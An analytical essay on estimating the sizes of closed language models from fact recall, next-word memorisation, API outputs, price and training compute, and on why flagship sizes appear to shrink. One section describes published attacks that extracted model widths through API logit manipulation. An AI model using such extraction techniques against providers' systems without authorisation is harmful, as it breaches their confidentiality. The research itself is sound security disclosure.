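The size estimate for GPT-4.1 is probably too high. The model answered almost every question, and got 52 percent of tier 6 and 77 percent of tier 7 wrong. The revised rule does not penalize wrong answers, so lucky guesses raise the score. SmolLM2-360M, an open-weight model with only 0.36 billion parameters, scored 18 percent in tier 7, just below GPT-5.5's 20 percent and far above Claude Opus 4.7's 7 percent. A model that small can hardly know such obscure facts, so most of those points must come from luck or lenient marking. Eighteen points in one tier add 2.6 points to the overall score, enough to raise a size estimate by about 45 percent.

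The estimated size falls by a factor of 2.8 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 answered fewer of the tier 6 questions, with wrong answers falling from 26 to 14 percent and right answers from 44 to 27 percent. It could be a smaller model, or one of the same size that refuses more often. Li suggests that the models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 were similar in size but trained on different data.

GPT-5.5 is a clearer case of growth. It got 67 percent of tier 6 right, up from GPT-5's 44 percent, while its share of wrong answers rose only from 26 to 31 percent. Its estimated size is 2.7 times GPT-5's, close to the threefold difference in price. Size estimates based on factual answers and on price are both uncertain, but they rest on different evidence, and a higher price doesn't itself raise a model's score on factual questions.

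It is less certain that GPT-5.5 is also larger than GPT-4's leaked size of 1.8 trillion parameters. Taken at face value, the interval gives about a 90 percent chance that it is. But the estimate extrapolates beyond the largest open-weight model in the fit, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and one of the stricter scoring rules puts GPT-5.5 at 1.5 trillion.

Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, depends less on guessing. In tier 6 it got 60 percent of the questions right and 15 percent wrong. The revised rule gives its lowest size estimate, 3.5 trillion parameters. Adding a penalty while keeping the floor raises the estimate to between 4.3 and 5.8 trillion.

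### Why Claude Opus appears to shrink

Three successive versions of Claude Opus show how strongly refusals affect the estimates.

| Model | Score | Right in tier 5 | Wrong in tier 5 | Estimated total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 77% | 7% | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 59% | 5% | 0.54 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 41% | 4% | 0.24 trillion |

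The table's fivefold drop in Opus's estimated size over two releases is more likely due to the newer versions refusing more often than to Anthropic making the model smaller. Opus 4.6 answered about 84 percent of the tier 5 questions and Opus 4.8 answered only 45 percent, but just over nine in ten of each version's answers were right. These figures alone don't rule out a smaller model, because one that knew less and refused by the same standard could produce the same pattern.

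Estimates for the same model with and without reasoning are better evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 56.1 percent without reasoning and 70.7 percent with it, which gives estimates of 101 billion and 840 billion parameters. Reasoning can help a model retrieve a fact or make it more willing to answer, but it can't add facts to the parameters. The estimates can therefore differ eightfold with no change in the model's size. Without reasoning, the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is only 49 billion parameters, which is hard to believe given that Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for it.

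Similarly, Li reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored 21.5 points lower overall. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds. That is sensible, but it means the method can't show whether Opus shrank.

The paper also provides only a weak check on Musk's figure of 5 trillion parameters for Opus. The first version's estimate of 5.3 trillion for Opus 4.6 with reasoning seemed to support him. The revised formula gives 1.6 trillion, with an interval of 0.5 to 5.1 trillion that only just includes Musk's figure.

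### Models with stated sizes

The sizes that Musk gave for the Grok models and Alibaba for Qwen3-Max allow a more direct check.

| Model | Stated size | Estimate from recall | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 0.64 to 6.5 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 3 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 0.62 to 6.3 trillion |
| Grok 4.20 | about 0.5 trillion | 0.69 trillion | 0.21 to 2.2 trillion |
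| Qwen3-Max | 1 trillion | 0.60 trillion | 0.19 to 1.9 trillion |

All four stated sizes fall within the intervals, and the estimates are off by less than a factor of 2. That is a good result, although Grok 3 and Grok 4 again count as only one test. It doesn't show that the revised scoring is more accurate than the first version, since the first version put Grok 4 at 3.2 trillion parameters, even closer to Musk's figure.

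The estimates also understate how much Grok shrank. By Musk's figures, Grok 4.20 has a sixth of Grok 4's parameters, but the estimate from recall is a little over a third. If the method understated the change from GPT-4 to GPT-4o to the same degree, the true factor would be about 2.2 instead of 1.6. One pair of models is not enough to justify a correction, but it is another reason to treat 1.6 as a rough figure.

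Larger open-weight models could improve the method at the largest sizes, where it is weakest. When Li revised the paper, the fit included very few models with a trillion parameters or more, and the largest was DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose two readings differ twelvefold. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max have since extended the range of known sizes to 2.8 trillion parameters. If the fitted line stays straight over this range, Kimi K3 should score about 79 percent and Qwen3.8-Max about 78 percent. Much lower scores would mean that the formula underestimates the sizes of the largest closed models, and much higher scores would mean that it overestimates them.

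## Estimating size from memorised texts and other traces in the output

Tests of obscure facts underestimate models that refuse to answer when unsure. In May 2026, Nikolić instead tested closed models on predicting the next word of famous texts such as *Hamlet* and the Bible, which they have less reason to refuse. The method gives minimum sizes. The highest, 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, is less than a quarter of GPT-4's leaked size, so Opus could be smaller than GPT-4 or much larger.

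### Predicting the next word

Nikolić chose 37 texts that nearly every large training set probably contains, often in many copies, and four obscure recent works as a baseline. The test takes 100 random fragments from each text at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words, and asks the model for the next word. Given "be or not to be that is the", for example, a model should answer "question". Nikolić asks for each word with five differently worded prompts and counts it as correct if the model gets it right with any of the five. Each model answers 123,000 prompts in total.

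A model that is good at predicting text in general can often guess the next word of a book it hasn't memorised. The method therefore records two scores for each text and length: the accuracy itself, and the accuracy minus the average on the obscure works. That makes 37 × 6 × 2 = 444 numbers per model. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then finds the weighted sum of these numbers that varies most between models, which gives each model a single index, z. Nikolić fitted a curve to 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters:

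size in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z).

Each extra point on the index multiplies the estimated size by about 1.9, so a model with an index of 2 would have about 142 billion parameters.

Nikolić uses a second test to judge which of two models is larger. For each text, the test averages the difference in their accuracy over the six lengths, leaving 37 differences. If neither model had an advantage, each difference would be as likely to favour one model as the other, and flipping the signs at random would often produce a total as large as the real one. If that happens less than 5 percent of the time, Nikolić counts the model with the higher accuracy as larger. The test flips all six lengths of a text together because a model that has memorised *Moby Dick* unusually well will probably do well on it at every length.

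### Checks on open models

Nikolić left out each of the 19 dense models in turn and predicted its size from a curve fitted to the rest. Every prediction was within a factor of two of the actual size. When the paired test indicated that one dense model was larger than another, it was right about 91 percent of the time.

There is less evidence for the largest models, because the only two references above 124 billion parameters are versions of Llama 3.1 405B. When Nikolić left one out, the other stayed in the fit, so the check did not test whether the curve could predict the size of a model much larger than its references.

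The curve usually underestimates the size of MoE models, so Nikolić gives only a lower bound for each. The bound is either half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the MoE model beats in the paired test, whichever is higher. The table shows 6 of the 16 open MoE models in the study, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | Published total | Estimate from the curve | Lower bound | Bound as share of total |
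|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 667 | 405 | 40% |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1,000 | 198 | 111 | 11% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 286 | 143 | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 | 434 | 405 | 60% |
| ERNIE 4.5 300B | 300 | 89 | 44 | 15% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 80 | 51 | 35 | 44% |

Nikolić's lower bounds are valid for 15 of the 16 models, at 11 to 60 percent of their true size. The exception is the bound of 151 billion parameters for Microsoft's WizardLM-2 8x22B, which is 7 percent too high. Microsoft built the model on Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters. The paper reports the bound as valid, at 86 percent of the true size, because it lists the model at 176 billion, or 8 times 22. As with Mixtral 8x7B, multiplying the numbers in the name overstates the size.

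Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2-Pro both have about 1 trillion parameters, but the curve's estimate for one is 3.4 times its estimate for the other. Active parameters don't explain much of this variation. Qwen3-Next uses 3 billion parameters per token and has an estimated size of 51 billion, while ERNIE uses 47 billion and has an estimated size of 89 billion. Nikolić concludes that no fixed multiplier can turn the bounds into sizes.

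### Bounds for closed models

Nikolić treats every closed model as a possible MoE model. The main results, in billions of parameters, are:

| Model | Estimate from the curve | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 866 | 433 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 563 | 405 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 572 | 405 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 638 | 405 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 144 | 104 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 435 | 217 |
| GPT-5.4 | 163 | 111 |
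| GPT-4.1 | 122 | 111 |
| GPT-4o | 139 | 111 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 96 | 104 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 | 9 |

Several bounds are identical because they are the sizes of reference models. The bound of 111 billion is the size of Command A, a dense model from Cohere, and 405 billion is the size of the two Llama versions. There are no reference models between 124 and 405 billion, so the paired test gives the same bound to a model with 150 billion parameters as to one with 400 billion. It also can't give a bound above 405 billion. Opus 4.6 has a higher bound, 433 billion, only because that is half of its estimate from the curve. A bound of 1.8 trillion would require an estimate of 3.6 trillion from the curve, nine times the size of the largest model used to fit it.

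Models with the same bound can differ widely in size. Four of the open models have a bound of 111 billion parameters, but their true sizes range from 397 billion to 1 trillion. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 also have this bound, so GPT-5.4 could be more than twice the size of GPT-4.1. Their equal bounds therefore don't establish the "strict parameter ceiling" at OpenAI that Nikolić suggests they indicate.

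The results for Google are better evidence of growth. The curve's estimate rose 4.4-fold from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, and 5.8-fold between the corresponding Flash-Lite models. Nikolić suggests that Google added parameters or used more of them for each token, but a change in training data could also have raised both estimates. The comparison also covers only Google's efficient models. Nikolić left out the Pro models because users can't switch off their reasoning, which could improve the predictions.

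### Why the bounds can't show shrinkage

The method would need a maximum for GPT-4o below a minimum for GPT-4 to show that GPT-4o is smaller. But it gives no maximum for a model that may be an MoE, and Nikolić didn't test GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo (because of its cost) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A minimum of 111 billion parameters for GPT-4o is compatible with both Erdil's estimate of 200 billion and a size of 1.8 trillion.

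The bound is more useful against very low estimates. If the fact-recall test had overestimated GPT-4o as badly as it did DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-4o would have only 72 billion parameters. The paired test makes that unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because some of its results are wrong and half of the curve's estimate is only 69 billion.

The curve's own estimates could be used instead. The curve puts GPT-4o at 139 billion parameters. If the model is dense, allowing for a factor of two either way gives 70 to 280 billion. For the 15 open MoE models with correctly listed sizes, the curve gives 20 to 67 percent of the total parameters. If GPT-4o is an MoE model and behaves like them, it has about 210 to 700 billion. Both ranges are well below GPT-4's leaked size.

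But the same calculation gives Qwen3.6-Max-Preview at most about 490 billion parameters. Alibaba had published a size of 1 trillion for Qwen3-Max, an earlier model in the same line, and it seems very unlikely that the company then halved the size. The ranges for GPT-4o therefore only weakly support Erdil's conclusion.

### Where the two memory tests disagree

Li's fact-recall test also relies on memory, but its size estimates are often very different from Nikolić's. The table compares estimates from Nikolić's curve and Li's revised formula, in billions of parameters and without extra reasoning.

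| Model | Next-word test | Fact recall | Fact recall relative to next-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 122 | 2,150 | 18 times |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 | 245 | 14 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 163 | 1,060 | 6.5 times |
| GPT-4o | 139 | 390 | 2.8 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 866 | 1,260 | 1.5 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 563 | 760 | 1.3 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 572 | 49 | 0.09 times |

Fact recall puts Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 15 times the size of Sonnet 4, probably because Sonnet 4 declined to answer most of Li's harder questions. The next-word test puts the two models at almost the same size. It is more believable here because it is unlikely to trigger refusals, and one of its prompts includes an explicit request for a best guess.

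Refusals can't explain the gap between the estimates for OpenAI's models, because they would lower the fact-recall estimates, which are already the higher ones. Lucky guesses explain part of the gap for GPT-4.1, but even with a one-point penalty for wrong answers, Li's estimate is 1.2 trillion parameters, ten times Nikolić's. The gap is wider for GPT-4.1 mini, which Nikolić puts at 21 billion and Li at about 500 billion.

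The next-word test may therefore underestimate OpenAI's models, because size isn't the only thing that affects how much of a famous book a model remembers. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize*, found that models memorise their training text until their capacity is full. If the 37 texts come to 10 million tokens and each token takes 4 bits to store, about 11 million parameters could hold all of them at 3.6 bits per parameter. Every model in the next-word study is far larger than that. The models differ in how much of these texts they retain while learning everything else.

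Retention also depends on how often the model saw each text. A developer that removes duplicates from its training data will have fewer copies of *Hamlet*, so its models will look smaller. Nikolić assumes that famous texts are about equally common in every developer's data, because models largely agree on which of the 37 are easiest (an average rank correlation of 0.91). But the models would still agree if one developer had removed most copies of every text.

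Later training can also lower the estimate. Nikolić notes that a model trained to specialise in code may forget literature, and that a developer might suppress recitation of books for copyright reasons. OpenAI may have done something like this, since all four of its models in the table look larger when size is estimated from factual knowledge than from memorised texts, but there is no direct evidence of it.

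Sparsity could also explain the gap between the two estimates, because total parameters predict fact recall fairly well, while the next-word test usually underestimates the total for MoE models. But sparsity doesn't fully explain the gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If it is an MoE model with 245 billion parameters, the next-word estimate is only 7 percent of its total, compared with at least 20 percent for the 15 open MoE models. If it is dense, the next-word test gives 9 to 34 billion parameters and fact recall gives about 77 to 780 billion, and these ranges don't overlap. Either way, at least one of the two methods is badly wrong about this model.

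### Width inferred from API outputs

Older evidence about GPT-3.5 Turbo comes from two research teams who showed in early 2024 that outsiders could measure a model's width through its API, the interface that lets other software use the model.

In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, by a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces a score for every possible next token. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens computes 100,000 scores from only a few thousand numbers. If the width is 4,096, any list of scores can be reconstructed as a weighted sum of 4,096 independent lists. Researchers can therefore find the width by collecting lists for many different prompts until the number of independent lists stops rising.

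OpenAI's API gave only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise the score of any token. By pushing a few tokens at a time into the top five, the researchers could recover the full list of scores.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues measured widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, spending $1 or $2 on each. They also measured two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed all five results but asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo numbers.

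In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 lists of next-token probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that the number of linearly independent lists levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the model's true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the count. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably had about as many active parameters.

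That guess is reasonable but uncertain, because the width of OpenAI's babbage-002 is not a power of two. A width of 4,608 would fall within the measured range, and Google's dense model Gemma 2 27B has that width. Nikolić's range of 9 to 34 billion parameters for a dense GPT-3.5 Turbo includes 27 billion but not 7 billion.

Width alone doesn't determine a model's total size, which also depends on the number of layers and, in an MoE model, the number of experts. Meta's first LLaMA 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen3-235B all have a width of 4,096, but they have about 7, 47 and 235 billion parameters respectively. Finlayson and colleagues noted that GPT-3.5 Turbo could be much larger if it was an MoE model. So even if its width is 4,096, it could be as large as the fact-recall test suggests.

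OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the method. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most commercial developers now reveal the probability of only the token the model chose, and no longer let users adjust token scores. The paper presents a method that works within these limits. In tests on 32 open models, it estimated width fairly well, and the number of layers and total parameters more roughly. The layer and parameter estimates also use the time a model takes to start answering, so on a closed model they would face some of the same uncertainty about chips and software as other estimates based on speed.

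## Flagship models, efficient models and large models that were withdrawn

Even exact parameter counts wouldn't settle whether frontier models have shrunk, because the answer also depends on which models are compared. Leading developers sell models in several tiers at once, and the best model on sale sometimes comes from a middle tier. Some very large models were sold only briefly or never sold at all.

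### When the top tier isn't the best

Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024 in three tiers, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in ascending order of price. Three months later it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outperformed Claude 3 Opus at a fifth of the price. Anthropic's best model then came from the middle tier until Claude Opus 4 arrived in May 2025.

Similarly, Google's largest model at the start of 2024 was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but in February the company introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a mid-size model of about the same quality. Epoch AI estimates that Ultra took 5.0 × 10²⁵ operations to train and 1.5 Pro took 1.6 × 10²⁵. Its 2025 list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations includes later Pro models from Google but no later Ultra.

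In 2026, Anthropic added a tier above Opus. It sells the model as Claude Fable and offers approved organisations a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos. In August, the new tier scored slightly lower than Opus on Artificial Analysis's index, with 62 for Claude Fable 5 and 63 for Claude Opus 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A month later, the comparison table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* showed Fable 5.1 ahead of Opus 5, at 65.7 to 63.1.

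A one-point gap means little, and Fable's score may include another model's answers. Artificial Analysis lists Fable as tested "with fallback", which presumably means another model answers when Fable's safeguards trigger a refusal. When OpenAI ran Fable 5.1 on a health benchmark, it used Opus 5 in those cases.

OpenAI also added a higher tier. Its GPT-5.6 family of July 2026 had Sol at the top, then Terra, then Luna. In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra above Sol, and in November OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described Sol as the "efficient, versatile model for everyday work". Sol had gone from flagship to efficient model in about four months. Its price for a million output tokens fell from $30 to $10 over the same period, while Astra launched at $50, so whether prices rose or fell depends on whether one compares OpenAI's flagships or its Sol models.

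The ranking can also depend on the version of the index. OpenAI's table used an older version, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9 and well behind Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) uses a newer version, on which Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53, six points above Sol.

### How mixing tiers distorts a trend

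Suppose a developer called Linden sells models in two tiers, middle and large. In its second year, it skips an update of the large tier when its new middle model is better than the old large one. In its fourth year, it adds an extra-large tier. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Year | Middle tier | Large tier | Extra-large tier | Size of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 | none | 1,000 |
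| 2 | 300 | no new model | none | 300 |
| 3 | 450 | 1,500 | none | 1,500 |
| 4 | 600 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The best model shrinks by 70 percent in the second year, grows fivefold in the third and more than triples in the fourth. These swings occur because the best model moves from one tier to another. No tier shrinks, and the middle tier never grows by more than half in a year.

Linden's customers do get their best answers from a smaller model in the second year, so for them the fall in size is real. Erdil made this kind of comparison, since one of the models compared with GPT-4 came from Anthropic's middle tier. It is a fair way to judge how large the best available model is, but it predicts the next model's size poorly because the developer can bring back its large tier at any time.

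The tiers overlap further because developers let customers choose how long a model reasons, so a small model at a high setting competes with a larger one at a low setting. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that at every setting of Terra, the middle model, either Luna or Sol could do better for the same money or as well for less.

### GPT-4.5

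OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) calls it the company's largest model for chat and "very large and compute-intensive". OpenAI declined to give the model's size or the computing resources used to train it, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025).

In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the team was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several clusters of chips because no single cluster was large enough.

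At launch, only developers and subscribers to the $200-a-month ChatGPT plan could use GPT-4.5. Quartz reported that Altman called the model "giant" and "expensive" and said OpenAI had run out of GPUs. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) lists input tokens at $75 per million, 30 times the GPT-4o price, and output tokens at 15 times the GPT-4o price.

OpenAI's own results help explain why few customers thought GPT-4.5 was worth the money. The table compares it with GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

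| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o on every test, so the extra scale did improve performance. But on maths, science and coding it scored lower than a much cheaper model trained to reason before answering. It was clearly better only on factual questions, where having many parameters helps most.

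*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes the release of GPT-4.5 as "widely seen as disappointing". Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the newsletter he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, commonly called Claude 3.6 Sonnet. If so, OpenAI's largest model was worse than a mid-tier model at the work customers were most willing to pay for.

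Some of the disappointment may have come from expecting too much. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow plotted the benchmark scores of eight Llama 3 models against their training compute, and used the trend to predict how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction, though Epoch AI estimates that it used only three times GPT-4's compute. Under Chinchilla's law, the best dense model would be 3.2 times as large with ten times the compute, and 1.7 times as large with three times the compute.

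OpenAI warned at launch that it might not keep GPT-4.5 in its API. On 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks later, it told developers that it would remove the model, and it shut off access on 14 July, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The recommended replacement was GPT-4.1, which cost $2 per million input tokens, compared with $75 for GPT-4.5. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was similar or better on many key capabilities "at much lower cost and latency", in a statement quoted in ITdaily's *OpenAI wants to remove largest AI model GPT-4.5 from API*. ChatGPT subscribers kept access to GPT-4.5 until 26 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

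### Llama 4 Behemoth and Claude 3.5 Opus

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still training the model. Behemoth has 16 experts and 288 billion active parameters, and Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* gives the total as 2 trillion. These figures are close to the leaked ones for GPT-4, which are 16 experts, 277 billion active parameters and 1.8 trillion in total. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate of Behemoth's training compute, 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, implies about 30 trillion training tokens, more than twice the leaked number for GPT-4.

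If the leaks are right, Meta built a model similar in size and structure to GPT-4 two years later and trained it for much longer. Meta claimed that this model, Behemoth, beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and maths benchmarks. But within weeks its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, and Meta had moved the expected release from June to "fall or later". Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, attributes the new date to the Wall Street Journal.

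By July, Meta had finished training Behemoth but was holding it back because of weak internal results, according to a New York Times report summarised in BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. Testing reportedly stopped when Meta set up its Superintelligence Lab. Meta never released Behemoth. The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and Fortune (2026) described it as competitive with the leading models but not ahead of them in every area.

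Behemoth did have a use. Meta distilled it into two smaller models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and credited their quality to it. Customers could therefore benefit from a 2-trillion-parameter model that never appeared on any price list. (Scout has 109 billion total parameters, about a twentieth as many.)

Much less is known about Claude 3.5 Opus. The Decoder reports that Anthropic never released it. Anthropic may have stopped training it, found the results disappointing, or decided it would cost too much to serve. Amodei's denial that a larger model was used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet also covers 3.5 Opus, if Anthropic finished it. Anthropic didn't update its top tier for 14 months, so the best Claude model of late 2024 was a Sonnet.

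Two of these three models certainly existed, and both were very large. Developers were still building such models when Erdil wrote that frontier models had become smaller, but they had trouble making them good enough, soon enough, to justify the cost of running them. GPT-4.5 also complicates Erdil's forecast that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4. Erdil meant GPT-5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built GPT-4.5 as an attempt at GPT-5 and then gave it a lower version number.

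### GPT-5's training compute

Until GPT-5, OpenAI trained each whole-numbered GPT model with roughly 100 times as much compute as the previous one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5.

Developers divide training compute between pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, in which it learns to follow instructions and, since late 2024, to reason at length. Before the new reasoning methods, most developers put about 100 times as much compute into pre-training as into post-training. The new methods let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance, though the figure varies from one benchmark to another. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the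 same result with $20 million and $2 million.

OpenAI could have applied these methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI gives several reasons why it probably didn't. Reinforcement learning is slow and expensive with a large model. It also requires many experiments and carefully made practice tasks, and OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding.

Chips were also scarce. Continuing the hundredfold pattern would have meant a pre-training run of about 10²⁷ operations. You told Transformer that this would take at least 200,000 GPUs, when OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. Using that many for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", he said.

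Epoch AI's conclusion covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI mentions "big bets across pre-training" in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra but gives no figure to check that forecast against.

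### Why compute doesn't settle size

Training compute depends on active parameters and training tokens, not total parameters. Three models show how far training compute and total parameters can diverge. The GPT-4 sizes are leaked, and the compute figures are Epoch AI's.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | 277 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
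| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | all | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 2 trillion | 288 billion | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |

Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost twice as much compute as training GPT-4, with less than a quarter of the total parameters. Behemoth took 37 percent more compute than Llama 3.1 405B, with five times the total parameters but fewer active ones.

The same applies to closed models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, nearly twice as many as GPT-4. This is consistent with Erdil's estimate that GPT-4o was about a ninth of GPT-4's size. A dense model with 200 billion parameters would reach that compute with 32 trillion training tokens, or 158 per parameter, a lower ratio than Meta used for Llama 3 70B.

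Many of these estimates are also based on benchmark scores, which Epoch AI used to estimate compute when it had no details of the training. Its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, is more than twice its estimate for Claude 3 Opus, but because both were made this way, the difference mostly reflects Sonnet's higher scores. When tested on models of known compute, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its estimate for DeepSeek V2 was 4.6 times too high.

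GPT-5 was probably smaller than GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning is easier on a smaller model, and OpenAI charged a fifteenth as much for GPT-5's output as for GPT-4.5's. GPT-5 also used less training compute, but that could mean it was the same size and trained on fewer tokens. Neither the price nor the compute comparison shows whether GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.

### How much small models have improved

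Small models have improved. Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025) cites the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University, which found that the smallest model to score above 60 percent on the exam-like test MMLU in 2022 had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion parameters could do so, a 142-fold reduction.

The AI Index's starting point exaggerates the change. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU in March 2022 with only 70 billion parameters, so the AI Index must have left it out. The reduction from Chinchilla is 18-fold, which means that the size needed for this score halved about every six months, not every three and a half. Much of the larger figure is due to developers following Kaplan's law and training the biggest models of 2022 on too little text for their size.

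The same AI Index found that notable models were still getting larger on average. Both findings can be true because the smallest model able to reach a given score can shrink while the typical model released each year grows.

### The Densing Law

Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest turned this kind of progress into a general rule. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

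density = effective size / actual size,

where the effective size is the number of parameters that a standard reference model would need to perform equally well. If a 4-billion-parameter model does as well as a reference model with 12 billion would, its density is 3.

To find effective sizes, Xiao and colleagues first trained six small models with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss on benchmark answers from its size and training data. They then used larger open models to fit a curve that predicts benchmark score from loss. Using the curve and then the formula in reverse converts a model's score into a loss, and that loss into an effective size.

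They measured the density of 29 open-weight models released since February 2023, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Meta's first Llama models had a density below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and ModelBest's own MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. The record density doubled about every 3.3 months.

The method has several weaknesses, some of which the paper acknowledges. The reference models are tiny, so estimating the effective size of a strong model requires extrapolating far beyond them. Developers may also have trained on test questions or on synthetic text made to resemble them, which raises scores without making a model more capable in general.

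A less obvious problem lies in the formula for loss,

L = a / N^α + b / D^β,

where N and D are again parameters and training tokens. Xiao and colleagues fix D at 1 trillion tokens for the reference model. However large N becomes, the reference model's loss can't fall below the second term. As a tested model approaches that limit, a small gain in score produces a huge gain in effective size, and beyond it no reference model is large enough. The formula is therefore least reliable for the best models.

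Because D is fixed, a model trained on more text also gets a higher density. The law therefore largely measures overtraining, since Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth to more and better data. They note that Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

If the law held until December 2026, a model with about 450 million parameters could then match Llama 3.3 70B. That may be possible on a narrow benchmark, but it is hard to believe for obscure facts, where Li found little or no improvement among models of the same size.

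The law also describes only the densest model at each date, and most of those were small. Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open models in the study but not among the densest. Compressing a model didn't reliably make it denser. Of the pruned and distilled models that Xiao and colleagues tested, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than the larger model it came from. They suggest that developers hadn't trained the others for long enough.

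### Catching the old flagship

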